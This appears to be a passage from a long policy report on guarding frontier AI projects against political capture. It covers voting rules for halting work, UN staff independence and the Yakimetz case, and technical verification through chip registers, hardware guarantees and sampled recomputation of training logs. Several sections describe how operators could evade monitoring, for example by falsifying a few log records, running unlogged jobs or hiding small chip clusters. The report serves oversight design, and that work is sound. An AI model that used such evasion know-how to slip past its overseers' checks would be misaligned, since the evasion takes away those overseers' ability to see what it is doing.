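The best rule depends on how bad a missed capture is compared with a groundless halt. An economics paper on regulation, *Multiregulation and Development* (2013), gives a condition for two decision-makers who have to approve or reject projects. Requiring both to approve is better than letting either one approve if

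(1 − ν)(1 − *p*₁)*p*₁*V* > ν(1 − *p*₂)*p*₂*W*.

Here ν is the share of projects that are good, *p*₁ is the chance that a decision-maker approves a bad project, and *p*₂ is the chance that she approves a good one. *V* is the loss from a bad project and *W* is the gain from a good one. The (1 − *p*)*p* terms appear because the choice of rule matters only when the two decision-makers disagree.

This can be applied to oversight by treating a year's work as a project that needs approval, and as a bad project if someone has captured it. In the illustration, a team approves a bad project with probability *p*₁ = 0.3 and a good one with probability *p*₂ = 0.9. If capture happens in one year out of 100, either of two teams should be able to halt work as long as a missed capture does more than about 42 times as much harm as a groundless halt. With five teams, the same reasoning favours requiring two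 votes to halt work if the ratio is between about 55 and 1,150, one vote if it is higher, and three if it is somewhat lower.

Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about this ratio. People who think a captured AI project could produce a permanent dictatorship would put it in the thousands and accept frequent interruptions. Someone who expects a hostile state to overtake the project during a halt may think the two mistakes are almost equally bad.

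Any of these rules can fail if one country controls enough of the votes. Suppose three of the five governments follow the same ally. Under a three-vote rule, those three can stop work whenever their ally wishes, and the other two can never stop it without them. The chance of a groundless halt returns to 10% and the chance of an unstopped capture to 30%, the same as with one team, but five teams could still leak.

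The calculation also assumes that a team searches equally hard whether or not others are searching. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative principals who monitor the same official. Audits are costly and their findings leak, so each principal learns from the others' work. At some levels of cost, the principals monitor less than would serve their joint interests. If a similar temptation to rely on others raised each team's chance of missing a capture from 0.3 to 0.5, five teams would miss about 3% of attempts, even if any one of them could halt the project.

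### A monopoly with nobody outside it

An international project that solved all these problems could become dangerous because of its success. If its members banned frontier AI development everywhere else, no outside developer would have a comparable model for examining theirs, and there might be no outside government strong enough to resist them.

According to Forethought's note on world government, the project's governing board would probably have the final say over what its AI obeys, including when the written rules are unclear or someone wants to change them. If the AI then improved fast enough, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from building a similar system. The note calls these possibilities speculative. It also suggests that a group of governments would be harder for other countries to hold back than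 a single government, because the group could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful opponents outside.

Rivalry between the members would do little to protect other countries. A Japanese representative has good reason to stop an American president from taking Japan's share of control, but much less reason to object if the members jointly take something from Brazil or Nigeria. MacAskill's nine founding countries contain less than a tenth of the world's population. Outsiders who feared that the members would take from them might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres, and the note acknowledges all three dangers.

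MacAskill's draft treaty would make the arrangement temporary, with permanent rules due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These promises would help outsiders only while someone could enforce them. By the deadline, the members might have an overwhelming military advantage and strong reasons to extend their control.

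The Forethought note also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition matters much more than moving from a coalition to the whole world. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a reasonable argument about how many people's values would count, but it doesn't show how the people left out could restrain the coalition. People left out of any monopoly could make the same objection, and a purely American one would represent even fewer people. The objection is weaker against an inspection regime because states or companies would keep separate projects.

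### Rules that could limit the damage

Supporters of national representatives would limit what any one government can block. MacAskill's plan requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members only for major decisions, such as what the AI should obey, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. One small founder could not block such a decision, but four could. The kill switches place less of a limit on individual governments, since one determined leader could still stop the machines.

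A temporary veto would be a compromise. For a project run by the US government alone, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would let both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause, and would require a board's approval to train new models. An international project could let any team stop work for a week, then require three teams to extend the pause. At the rates in the illustration, five teams would cause one groundless pause every two years on average. A team with real evidence would have a week to persuade two others, and the president could not use the project's AI against them during that week.

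Compartmented access, in which each team sees only part of the project, would limit what a spy could steal. Some theoretical work supports dividing oversight. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) finds that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can make capture harder. In the case it analyses, the regulators propose the corrupt deal, whereas a president would probably approach the governments himself. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) finds that it also helps to separate the people who monitor a risky firm before an accident from those who investigate afterwards. An AI project could have one team approve a model for use and another investigate any later incident, so that nobody has to report their own mistake.

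Compartments reduce the number of people who can see each breach. If five teams each examine a different fifth of the project, the chance that a breach in any one part goes unreported returns to 30%. If each team examines two-fifths, with every part assigned to two teams, the chance falls to 9%, but a spy can then steal twice as much. MacAskill's split encryption of the weights, if it is technically feasible, would require six of the nine founding members to agree before anyone could unlock the complete file, but the teams could still learn the training methods.

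Members can also place their representatives in positions to watch one another. Kleine describes an informal rule in the European Commission that senior officials have deputies of a different nationality. A later president, Romano Prodi, required each commissioner's personal office to include at least three nationalities, and either its head or deputy head to come from a different country than the commissioner. Commission insiders told Kleine that information flowed much better afterwards. Commissioners still gave policy a national slant, but other governments could see how far it went. Kleine presents the case as a test of whether her theory is plausible. Governments also had less reason to cheat in the Commission's disputes over farm prices and markets than they would over control of a frontier model.

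Staggered terms would stop member governments from replacing the whole oversight team at once, for example during a war scare. If terms were also fixed, a government could not recall a representative as soon as she displeased it, though it could still decide what job she had afterwards. Rotating staff would make it harder for an inspector and the engineers she supervises to build up favours. Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, and that this helps explain why some governments move their officials around. But rotation would also give more people the chance to leak secrets. If each of five teams had ten people, two-year terms would give 250 people access over a decade, compared with 50 if nobody moved. Rotation would also do little to prevent a bargain between governments, because the next inspector would arrive with the same instructions.

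## The case for staff who answer to no government

An inspector's replacement gets the same instructions because both work for the same government. Supporters of an international civil service want the international body to recruit inspectors, pay them and decide their promotions, and they would give governments no right to instruct them. If the president then offered an inspector's government cheaper chips in return for her silence, that government would have no authority to order it.

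Since 1920, governments have been trying to set up international staffs that answer to no government, first in the League of Nations and then in the United Nations. They have also found ways to get around that independence.

### Article 100

The first paragraph of Article 100 of the United Nations Charter bars the Secretary-General and all UN staff from asking for or accepting instructions from a government or any other outside authority. They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials responsible only to the organisation. In the second paragraph, each member state promises to respect the international character of their work and not to try to influence them.

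An AI inspector under the same rule would break it by asking her embassy which findings it preferred, even if the embassy never replied. Because the rule also covers outside authorities, it would apply to the developer whose model she was testing, which matters if she used to work there. Her government would break the rule by hinting at what it wanted. But a hint can be hard to prove, and Article 100 sets no penalty for a government that breaks the rule.

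Dag Hammarskjöld, then UN Secretary-General, traced the rule that international staff answer to no government back to the League of Nations in his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). Under an early plan, nine national secretaries, each with a staff from their own country, would have taken turns serving the League's Council. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead built a single staff whose duties were to the League alone. The UN's founders copied the League's staff rules almost word for word. They put the rules in the Charter and bound governments as well as staff, because the conduct of German and Italian Fascists had shown that national pressure could weaken staff members' loyalty to the organization.

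When governments met in London in 1945 to set up the United Nations, they considered a proposal to let each government approve the appointment of its own nationals to the staff. Its sponsor argued that governments would have more confidence in people they had approved, and that those people would be fully independent once in post. Most states rejected the idea because they thought it would give governments an indirect way to put pressure on the Secretary-General. Before hiring anyone, an AI oversight body would have to decide whether to give governments the same power.

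### Khrushchev's objection and Hammarskjöld's reply

In September 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who accused Hammarskjöld of favouring the West in the Congo crisis, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each to represent the Western, socialist and neutral countries. He later told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld began his lecture with that remark. If it was true, he said, the world would be back where it was in 1919.

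In his reply, he conceded that an international civil servant will have sympathies and ideals, and that nobody should ask her to give them up. But she has to be aware of them and keep them from influencing her actions, as a judge must. At a press conference two weeks later, he said more bluntly that there may be no neutral man, but a person of integrity can still take neutral action. He also did not think that neutrality meant avoiding controversy. If an official angers a government by applying the agreed rules, the dispute is evidence that she is doing her job.

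Hammarskjöld was defending himself, and a government that distrusts an official will give little weight to her assurance that she has checked her own biases. His argument is stronger if other people can examine the official's conduct. An American evaluator may privately hope that her country stays ahead and still fail an American model that misses the pass mark. Her employer could have a Chinese and an American colleague grade the same results separately and compare their marks, or hide the models' origins from the graders. Hiding origins would work for tests but not for visits, because inspectors know whose data centre they are in.

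Applied to AI, Khrushchev's plan would put three directors in charge of the oversight team: one chosen by the United States and its allies, one by China and its partners, and one by the remaining countries. Each bloc would trust a report that its own director had signed. The plan also avoids a weakness in Hammarskjöld's, under which a government could suppress all the team's findings by winning over its only director.

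Whether three directors would do better than one depends on how they vote. In the earlier illustration, an overseer speaks up about a capture 70% of the time. If three independent directors must all agree before raising an alarm, they raise it in only 34% of cases (0.7³). If two are enough, the figure is 78%, slightly better than for one independent director. But the director from the host's bloc has an obvious reason to refuse. If he always does, the chance falls to 49% under the two-vote rule, because both of the others must speak up, and to zero under the unanimity rule.

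The Congo crisis also showed how hard the job of a single director can be. The Security Council had told Hammarskjöld to give military help to the Congo's central government, which then split into rival centres of power, each with foreign backers. He could not get new instructions because the member states disagreed too. He argued that he still had to act, and that the Charter, international law, earlier resolutions and a committee of the governments most involved could guide him. An AI oversight team would face much the same problem if a president and a legislature each claimed to speak for the host state. A single director could act where three from rival blocs might well deadlock, but one side would call her partisan. The founding agreement should therefore specify whose consent counts when a host government is divided.

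### How governments kept their hold

Both superpowers accepted Article 100 but kept managing their own nationals. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities ran highly publicised investigations into the loyalty of US citizens on the UN staff. President Truman's Executive Order 10422 of January 1953 then made loyalty checks routine for Americans employed there. According to Hammarskjöld, the UN agreed to receive information from governments but insisted on making its own decisions. If a Secretary-General dismissed someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on evidence he was not allowed to see, he would in effect be taking instructions from that government. Hammarskjöld said that the US government recognised this principle in its procedures.

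That account is too favourable to the UN. Hammarskjöld's predecessor, Trygve Lie, had already dismissed American employees who refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about Communist ties. Even when the organisation formally makes the final hiring decision, a director who needs the host government's goodwill will hesitate to hire someone with a bad report from its security service. Applicants know this, and some will avoid opinions or friendships that might lead to a bad report.

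The Soviet Union relied on short loans of staff to the UN. The most detailed description is *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), a US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report that American intelligence agencies prepared. It lists 773 Soviet citizens in the UN and its agencies, including 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency. They moved between short UN contracts and posts in Soviet ministries, and the Soviet mission reviewed their UN work. About a quarter of those in the Secretariat were reportedly intelligence officers. Each employee had to hand over his whole UN salary and received a diplomat's pay plus 10%. The intelligence agencies estimated that Moscow made $20 million a year from this arrangement, or roughly $26,000 per person.

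A rival's intelligence services had every reason to make the picture look bad, and outsiders could not easily check the figure for spies. But a Soviet witness supports the central point. Arkady Shevchenko, a UN under-secretary-general who defected, wrote in his memoir that he often attended the morning briefing at the Soviet mission and received explicit instructions there, according to the press article *Spying at the U.N.* If the agencies described the salary arrangement correctly, anyone designing an AI inspectorate cannot assume that inspectors on the international payroll will keep their pay.

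Hammarskjöld thought that the UN could use some seconded officials, especially for short technical tasks. He worried about letting them exceed about a third of the staff, because their futures depended on their governments. A seconded AI inspector who defied her government would soon need another employer, and the UN gave little help to one Soviet official in that position.

### The Yakimetz case

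Vladimir Yakimetz worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977 on a five-year contract, on secondment from the Soviet government, according to the International Court of Justice's *Reading of the Advisory Opinion* (1987). He first revised Russian translations, then moved in 1981 to the office that planned UN programmes. The UN later extended his contract to 26 December 1983. On 8 February 1983, according to a United Nations summary of the case, the head of his office told Yakimetz that he intended to request another extension for him.

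The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States. On 10 February he resigned from his Soviet government posts and told the Secretary-General that he intended to live in America permanently. The Secretary-General barred him from UN premises until his contract ended. Stephen Schwebel (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, 1987) notes that the UN did not explain the ban to Yakimetz at the time. It told the court two years later that his presence might have been disruptive.

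In October Yakimetz asked for an extension or, preferably, a permanent career post. The UN refused the extension in November. He protested, citing a General Assembly resolution that promised "every reasonable consideration" for a career post to staff who had completed five years of good service. On 21 December the UN replied that he was in a different position from most staff because his contract rested on a secondment from his national civil service. The contract ran out five days later. In January, the *New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that an extension had required Soviet consent, which the Soviets had refused. Yakimetz formally applied for a permanent post anyway but, according to Schwebel, never received a reply.

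He also took his case to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes. It ruled against him in June 1984, holding that changing or renewing a secondment requires the employee, the UN and the lending government to consent. It also accepted the Secretary-General's assurance that he had given Yakimetz reasonable consideration for a career post. A UN committee then asked the International Court of Justice whether the Tribunal had made a legal error.

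On 27 May 1987 the Court upheld the Tribunal. It found unanimously that the Tribunal had not failed to exercise its jurisdiction, and by 11 votes to 3 that the Tribunal had made no error of law relating to the Charter. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987), the majority did not think it was their job to retry the case, and they found no evidence that any state had broken its promise under Article 100. They did not rule that a UN employee needs his government's approval. The Secretary-General himself had told the Tribunal that breaking with one's government was not in itself grounds for dismissal.

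The dissenters thought that the majority had avoided the real question. Schwebel argued that the letter of 21 December ruled out the consideration that the Secretary-General later claimed to have given, and that nobody had produced any evidence of it. He thought the Secretary-General had breached his duty under Article 100 by letting Soviet consent decide the matter. Robert Jennings objected that courts cannot control officials if they accept an official's word that he considered something properly. The American, British and Norwegian judges dissented and the Soviet judge did not, as Khrushchev might have predicted, but the Italian and Japanese judges also voted with the majority.

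The dissenters are more convincing on the facts, because the UN's own letter and the executive assistant's remark to the press both point to Soviet consent. But even on the majority's reading, a man with excellent performance ratings lost his job within a year of breaking with his government, and the courts took more than three years to rule that he had no remedy. Other seconded officials could take his case as a warning. Schwebel quotes the British lawyer Gerald Fitzmaurice, who argued before the same court in 1949 that an organisation cannot expect an employee to be faithful to it against his own state while he depends on that state for protection.

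An AI oversight body could give seconded inspectors the right to apply for permanent posts without their government's consent. An independent panel would decide each application within a fixed time and give written reasons. The body would probably also need a residence agreement with a country other than the inspector's own, since she might not be able to go home.

### Independent bodies for AI

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an independent institution called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else, though others could still develop narrower AI systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to show that states would agree to the ban.

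A less drastic option would be an inspection agency with its own permanent staff. The UN moved in this direction in Iraq. Its first weapons inspectorate there, UNSCOM, borrowed experts from governments, but the inspectors of its replacement, UNMOVIC, were UN employees. For AI, the UN so far has no inspectors, only a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, also stresses how much depends on the choice of António Guterres's successor as Secretary-General. The United States and China can each veto a candidate for that post, so an AI agency under the Secretary-General would answer to someone both had accepted. That might help the agency gain entry to their laboratories, but the veto would also tend to rule out anyone with a reputation for confronting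 either of them. A long, non-renewable term would give the agency's director less reason to please either government once in office. The UN's founders rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because they feared it would weaken his independence.

Others would look for independent overseers outside the civil service. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), propose a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier development. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but will settle for less if they expect someone else to give up. On this view, the United States and China would both prefer a shared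 slowdown to a race, but each fears being the only one to slow down, so they need verification and a witness that both believe. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang doubt that this could reassure a rival government, because the companies would engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves.

Their argument also shows how a witness's national loyalty can prevent a slowdown. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 7 whatever the other does, and slowing down while the other races is worth nothing. A government should then slow down only if it is at least 70% sure that the other will. Suppose it is 50% sure, and then a witness reports that the other country is keeping its word. If the government knows that the witness is honest and misses one case of cheating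 in ten, the report raises its confidence to 91%, and it slows down. If it sees an even chance that the witness takes orders from the other country and would cover up any cheating, the same report raises its confidence to only 65%, and it keeps racing. The values are invented, but a truthful report can fail in this way whenever the listener suspects its author.

Ordinary citizens chosen by lot have some advantages as witnesses. Nobody can groom them for the role years ahead, and they have no career in the institution to protect. But they have to go home afterwards, and a government that punishes dissent could intimidate its own citizens or refuse to let an outside body select them. The US government would also be unlikely to accept an assembly as neutral if its members were drawn in proportion to world population, since about 17 of every 100 would be Chinese and four American.

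An assembly would also be slow, so it could set rules for the inspectors more easily than it could replace them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests two tasks for it: setting the limits within which officials may act in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Setting limits beforehand could help with a problem that troubled Hammarskjöld, because a director who kept to limits set by a cross-section of the public would be harder to dismiss as a partisan. Global assemblies have little track record. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a permanent one, but that it would deal with climate first.

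### Finding the staff

An assembly would face the same shortage of experts as an agency, because it would need them to explain what was happening inside a model. Few people can examine a frontier model's training code for signs of tampering. Most of them work for a handful of companies in the United States and China, the two countries that an inspectorate would most need to watch.

Suppose 1,000 people in the world have the necessary skills, of whom 600 are American, 200 Chinese and 200 from elsewhere. An agency that hired 50 of them on merit alone might end up with 30 Americans. If it allowed no more than ten from any one country, it would need to attract fewer than 2% of the qualified Americans and 5% of the qualified Chinese, but 15% of those from elsewhere. It could lower its standards for that last group, or train people itself, which would take time. Article 101 of the Charter makes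 competence and integrity paramount in hiring and gives geography less weight. A team of 30 Americans might be the most competent one available, but the Chinese government would not believe its report on an American laboratory.

The shortage also weakens the main advantage of permanent careers. In the earlier example, an inspector on a three-year posting could gain the equivalent of four years' salary by obeying her government, and dismissal would cost her three at most, so even certain detection would not deter her. With 23 years left in a permanent post, she could lose up to 23 years' salary, and she would do better to stay honest as long as the chance of being caught was above about 17% (4/23). That calculation assumes she could not find other work. A good AI engineer could get a better-paid job at a company, so the threat of dismissal would work best on the least skilled inspectors.

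An inspector who hopes to work for an AI developer next year is in much the same position as an official on loan from a ministry, so developers threaten her independence too. The agency could forbid its staff to work for any company they had inspected for several years after leaving, but fewer people would then apply. It could also hold back a large part of their pay until retirement. MAGIC would largely remove the problem, because a worldwide ban on frontier AI development elsewhere would leave no other employer for people who wanted to do that work. But the ban would also leave nobody outside MAGIC with similar skill to check its work.

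Security clearance is the strongest means governments would still have of controlling who works as an international inspector. Before an inspector can handle model weights, someone has to check her debts, her foreign contacts and her past. Hammarskjöld acknowledged that the UN could not have an investigative service like those of national governments and had to rely on theirs for information about applicants. An AI agency would have to do the same. The inspector's own government would hold most of the records about her, and the host government would decide whether to let her in. Either could block her appointment without explaining why, yet these are the two governments she most needs to be independent of. A host can also exclude people by nationality alone, as shown by the US order of June 2026 that restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

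Some of this is negotiable. The agency could adopt the rule that the UN claimed in the 1950s, under which governments supply evidence and the director decides. It could also ask several countries to vet each candidate, so that no single security service held the only file on that person. Neither rule would force a host to admit someone it believed to be a spy, and sometimes the host would be right. The host might also withdraw permission in the middle of an investigation. Yakimetz could not enter his own office for more than ten months while his contract was still valid. If the host had to tell every member state immediately whenever it shut out an inspector, it could still shut inspectors out, but the other governments would know that they could no longer see that part of the project.

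## The case for separate national projects and verification by technical means

Every inspector described so far needs a visa and access to the building, and the host government can revoke both. Some researchers conclude that rival powers should not build AI together or rely on one another's people. Each country would keep its own project and judge the other's by evidence that is hard to fake, such as the number of chips it owns, the electricity they draw, and whether a calculation gives the same answer when repeated. Much of this evidence would come from instruments rather than inspectors, whom a government could influence with promotions or threats.

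Separate projects would also avoid the monopoly that worries critics of a joint project, because a president who captured the American project would still face a Chinese one. The drawback is that each leader would stay in charge of his own project.

### Binding limits or parallel work

People who favour separate projects disagree about whether rivals should try to restrict each other. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction, want strict limits. Their proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work), require approval from a new international agency for runs between 10²²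 and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities that the agency could monitor.

These limits would leave each country with a project that mostly runs existing models. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted computation to train. In their later version of the MIRI plan, the United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would verify the other's compliance itself. If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a violator, members could escalate, and the earlier draft explicitly allows them to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort. Scher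 and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Their officials and scientists would meet to share warnings about new threats and ways of testing whether a model can do dangerous things, such as design new pathogens. He would even let an adversary have a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. But he would not relax American chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, because a government that adopted safeguards only as a concession would apply them half-heartedly.

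Sheehan thinks that in a long technical conversation, American officials could tell whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a risk, and could use this to predict what China might do. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises. The talks Washington and Beijing began in September are close to what he describes, and require no access to data centres. But they would be little use against capture, since a president's scientists could discuss safety expertly while he used their best model against his opponents. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. Anything stricter would need a way to check what the other side is doing.

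### Counting the chips

Verification would start with a register of AI chips. The MIRI draft would require governments to list the type, number and location of the chips in every covered cluster, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to record anyone removing one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that such low-tech inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. A newer idea is to verify each chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be elsewhere.

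Newly made chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think it is feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. A cheat would have to divert chips on the way or build a secret factory, and they think nobody could build one for frontier chips today.

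Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, but about a million would remain untraced. A government could leave some of these off its register, and inspectors would not notice, even if they counted every declared chip correctly.

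### Confirming what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, and so tell whether it is suitable for a weapon. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no comparable physical trace. A chip that trained a banned model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions, so verifiers need to collect evidence while the chips are running.

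One source of evidence is the chip itself. Its built-in security could allow it to run only approved system software, which would sign a record of every job. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic using such features. An operator would have to break the chip's security to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' hardware. Makers often cannot repair such flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

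Separate devices could instead monitor the chips from outside. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so a cheat would have to disguise banned work as permitted work or find a route around the tap. Power meters would show whether the chips did more work than the operator declared, though a cheat could hide some work within the meters' margin of error. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that could conceal 5% of its work would have the equivalent of 500 chips to use in secret. Running at half their rated speed, those chips could complete a training run at the MIRI limit in about seven weeks.

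A cruder method is to make banned work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Anyone trying to cheat would have to add hidden cables, which inspectors know how to look for. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, although it would slow some legitimate work.

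The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would stop violations as well as detect them. A secure processor next to each AI chip would monitor the instructions going in and out, and block any that broke the agreed rules. It could, for example, halt a training run at a set size until the model passed a safety test. A protective enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor would check compliance on the spot, so the operator would not have to send details of its work to a foreign government. Anyone trying to cheat would have to open the enclosure without disabling the chip, or find a flaw in the processor's software.

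Ammann, who helped develop the proposal, and Hastings-Woodhouse would let a quorum of authorised parties update the rules as the technology changed. This power could be a target, because anyone who could change the rules alone could switch off a rival's AI. Requiring both Washington and Beijing to approve each change would prevent this, but it would also let either block an urgent update. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many verification technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They expected that people could get around both on-chip and external methods until research made substantial progress.

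If no method gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft would have operators switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as reliable even in the worst case. But it is very expensive, so a government would agree to it only if it greatly feared the other side's AI.

### Logging a training run and repeating part of it

To check a permitted training run, the verifier needs a record that the operator cannot rewrite later. During the run, the operator would save regular snapshots of the model weights, along with the data and code used between them. It would keep these files but immediately give the verifier a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The verifier would learn almost nothing from the hashes, but the operator could no longer swap the files unnoticed.

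Later, the verifier would choose one stretch of the run. A computer that both sides trusted would load the snapshot from the start of that stretch, repeat the training steps, and compare the outcome with the next snapshot. Only the result of that comparison would leave the room. If the two matched, the operator had probably trained the model as it claimed.

A cheat would have to invent a false history that still gave the right results when verifiers repeated part of it. Baker and colleagues warn that this may be possible and that verifiers would need extra tests to catch it. Computers don't always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a large calculation, so verifiers have to allow small differences, and a cheat could try to stay within them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of proof as still needing research and development.

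Neither a perfect match nor a fingerprint of the weights would reveal a secret loyalty that an insider had planted through the training data. Someone would still have to examine the data and test the finished model.

### How many records to check

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so verifiers would check a random sample. If 1% of the records are false, each randomly chosen record has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 of them are all genuine is

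0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

so 300 checks would find at least one false record with a probability of about 95%. This hardly depends on the size of the log. Three hundred checks work about as well on ten million records as on a hundred thousand. The share of false records matters far more:

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Chance that 3,000 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
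| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large training run than a small misuse. A banned run that occupied a tenth of a data centre would leave false records throughout the log. The president in the opening example might need only 50 sessions with the model to plan his campaign against the legislature. If his staff falsified the 50 records of those sessions in a log of a million, 300 checks would have a 1.5% chance of finding any of them.

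Even for large violations, the 95% figure holds only if neither side can influence which records are chosen and the operator hands over the hashes before the sample is drawn. If the hashes came later, the operator could alter the chosen records first. To draw one record from a million, each government could pick a number between one and a million and seal it, on paper or with cryptography. They would then open both numbers and add them, subtracting a million if the total exceeded a million. The result would be random as long as at least one government had picked at random. The government that opened its number second could work out the result beforehand and refuse to open if it disliked it, so the agreement should count a refusal as a failed check.

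The recomputation must also be done honestly and accurately. If it detected only half of the false records it examined, the chance of catching the cheat would fall from 95% to 78%. If it wrongly rejected one genuine record in a thousand, an honest operator would fail at least one of its 300 checks 26% of the time, so verifiers would need to repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

Finally, the log has to be complete. Sampling only checks recorded jobs, so an operator could run a secret job, leave it out of the log, and pass every check. To detect this, verifiers would have to compare the total work in the log with what the chips could have done in that time, using the power meters and network taps described above. A fault in those instruments could make the whole sample misleading.

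### Looking for undeclared sites

A government that expected to fail these checks could do the work somewhere else. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. The cooling units on a data centre with about 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

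That is a serious problem for the MIRI limits. A hundred H100s running at half their rated speed would take about eight months to finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 would take a little over three weeks. Satellites would be unlikely to detect either group, so the ban would depend on the chip register and on people willing to disclose what they know. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state determined to hide its work might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult.

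Hiding would also become easier over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. Scher and colleagues would slow this by restricting AI research, and the MIRI draft suggests the agency could interview researchers and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. Such surveillance could also help a president find the engineers most likely to expose him.

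Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and follow unusual purchases. Whistleblowers may know even more. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but are uncertain how well they would work. If 200 people knew about a secret site and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. If AI could do engineers' work, a government could keep the group small and choose people it considered especially loyal. The draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad, which might persuade someone who is afraid to report a site but not someone who believes in the project.

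When a tip seems credible, the MIRI draft would let the agency demand entry to the suspected site within 24 hours. A day is long enough to erase files and shut down a training run, but too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed. A majority of the agency's 15-member council would have to approve each visit, and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year.

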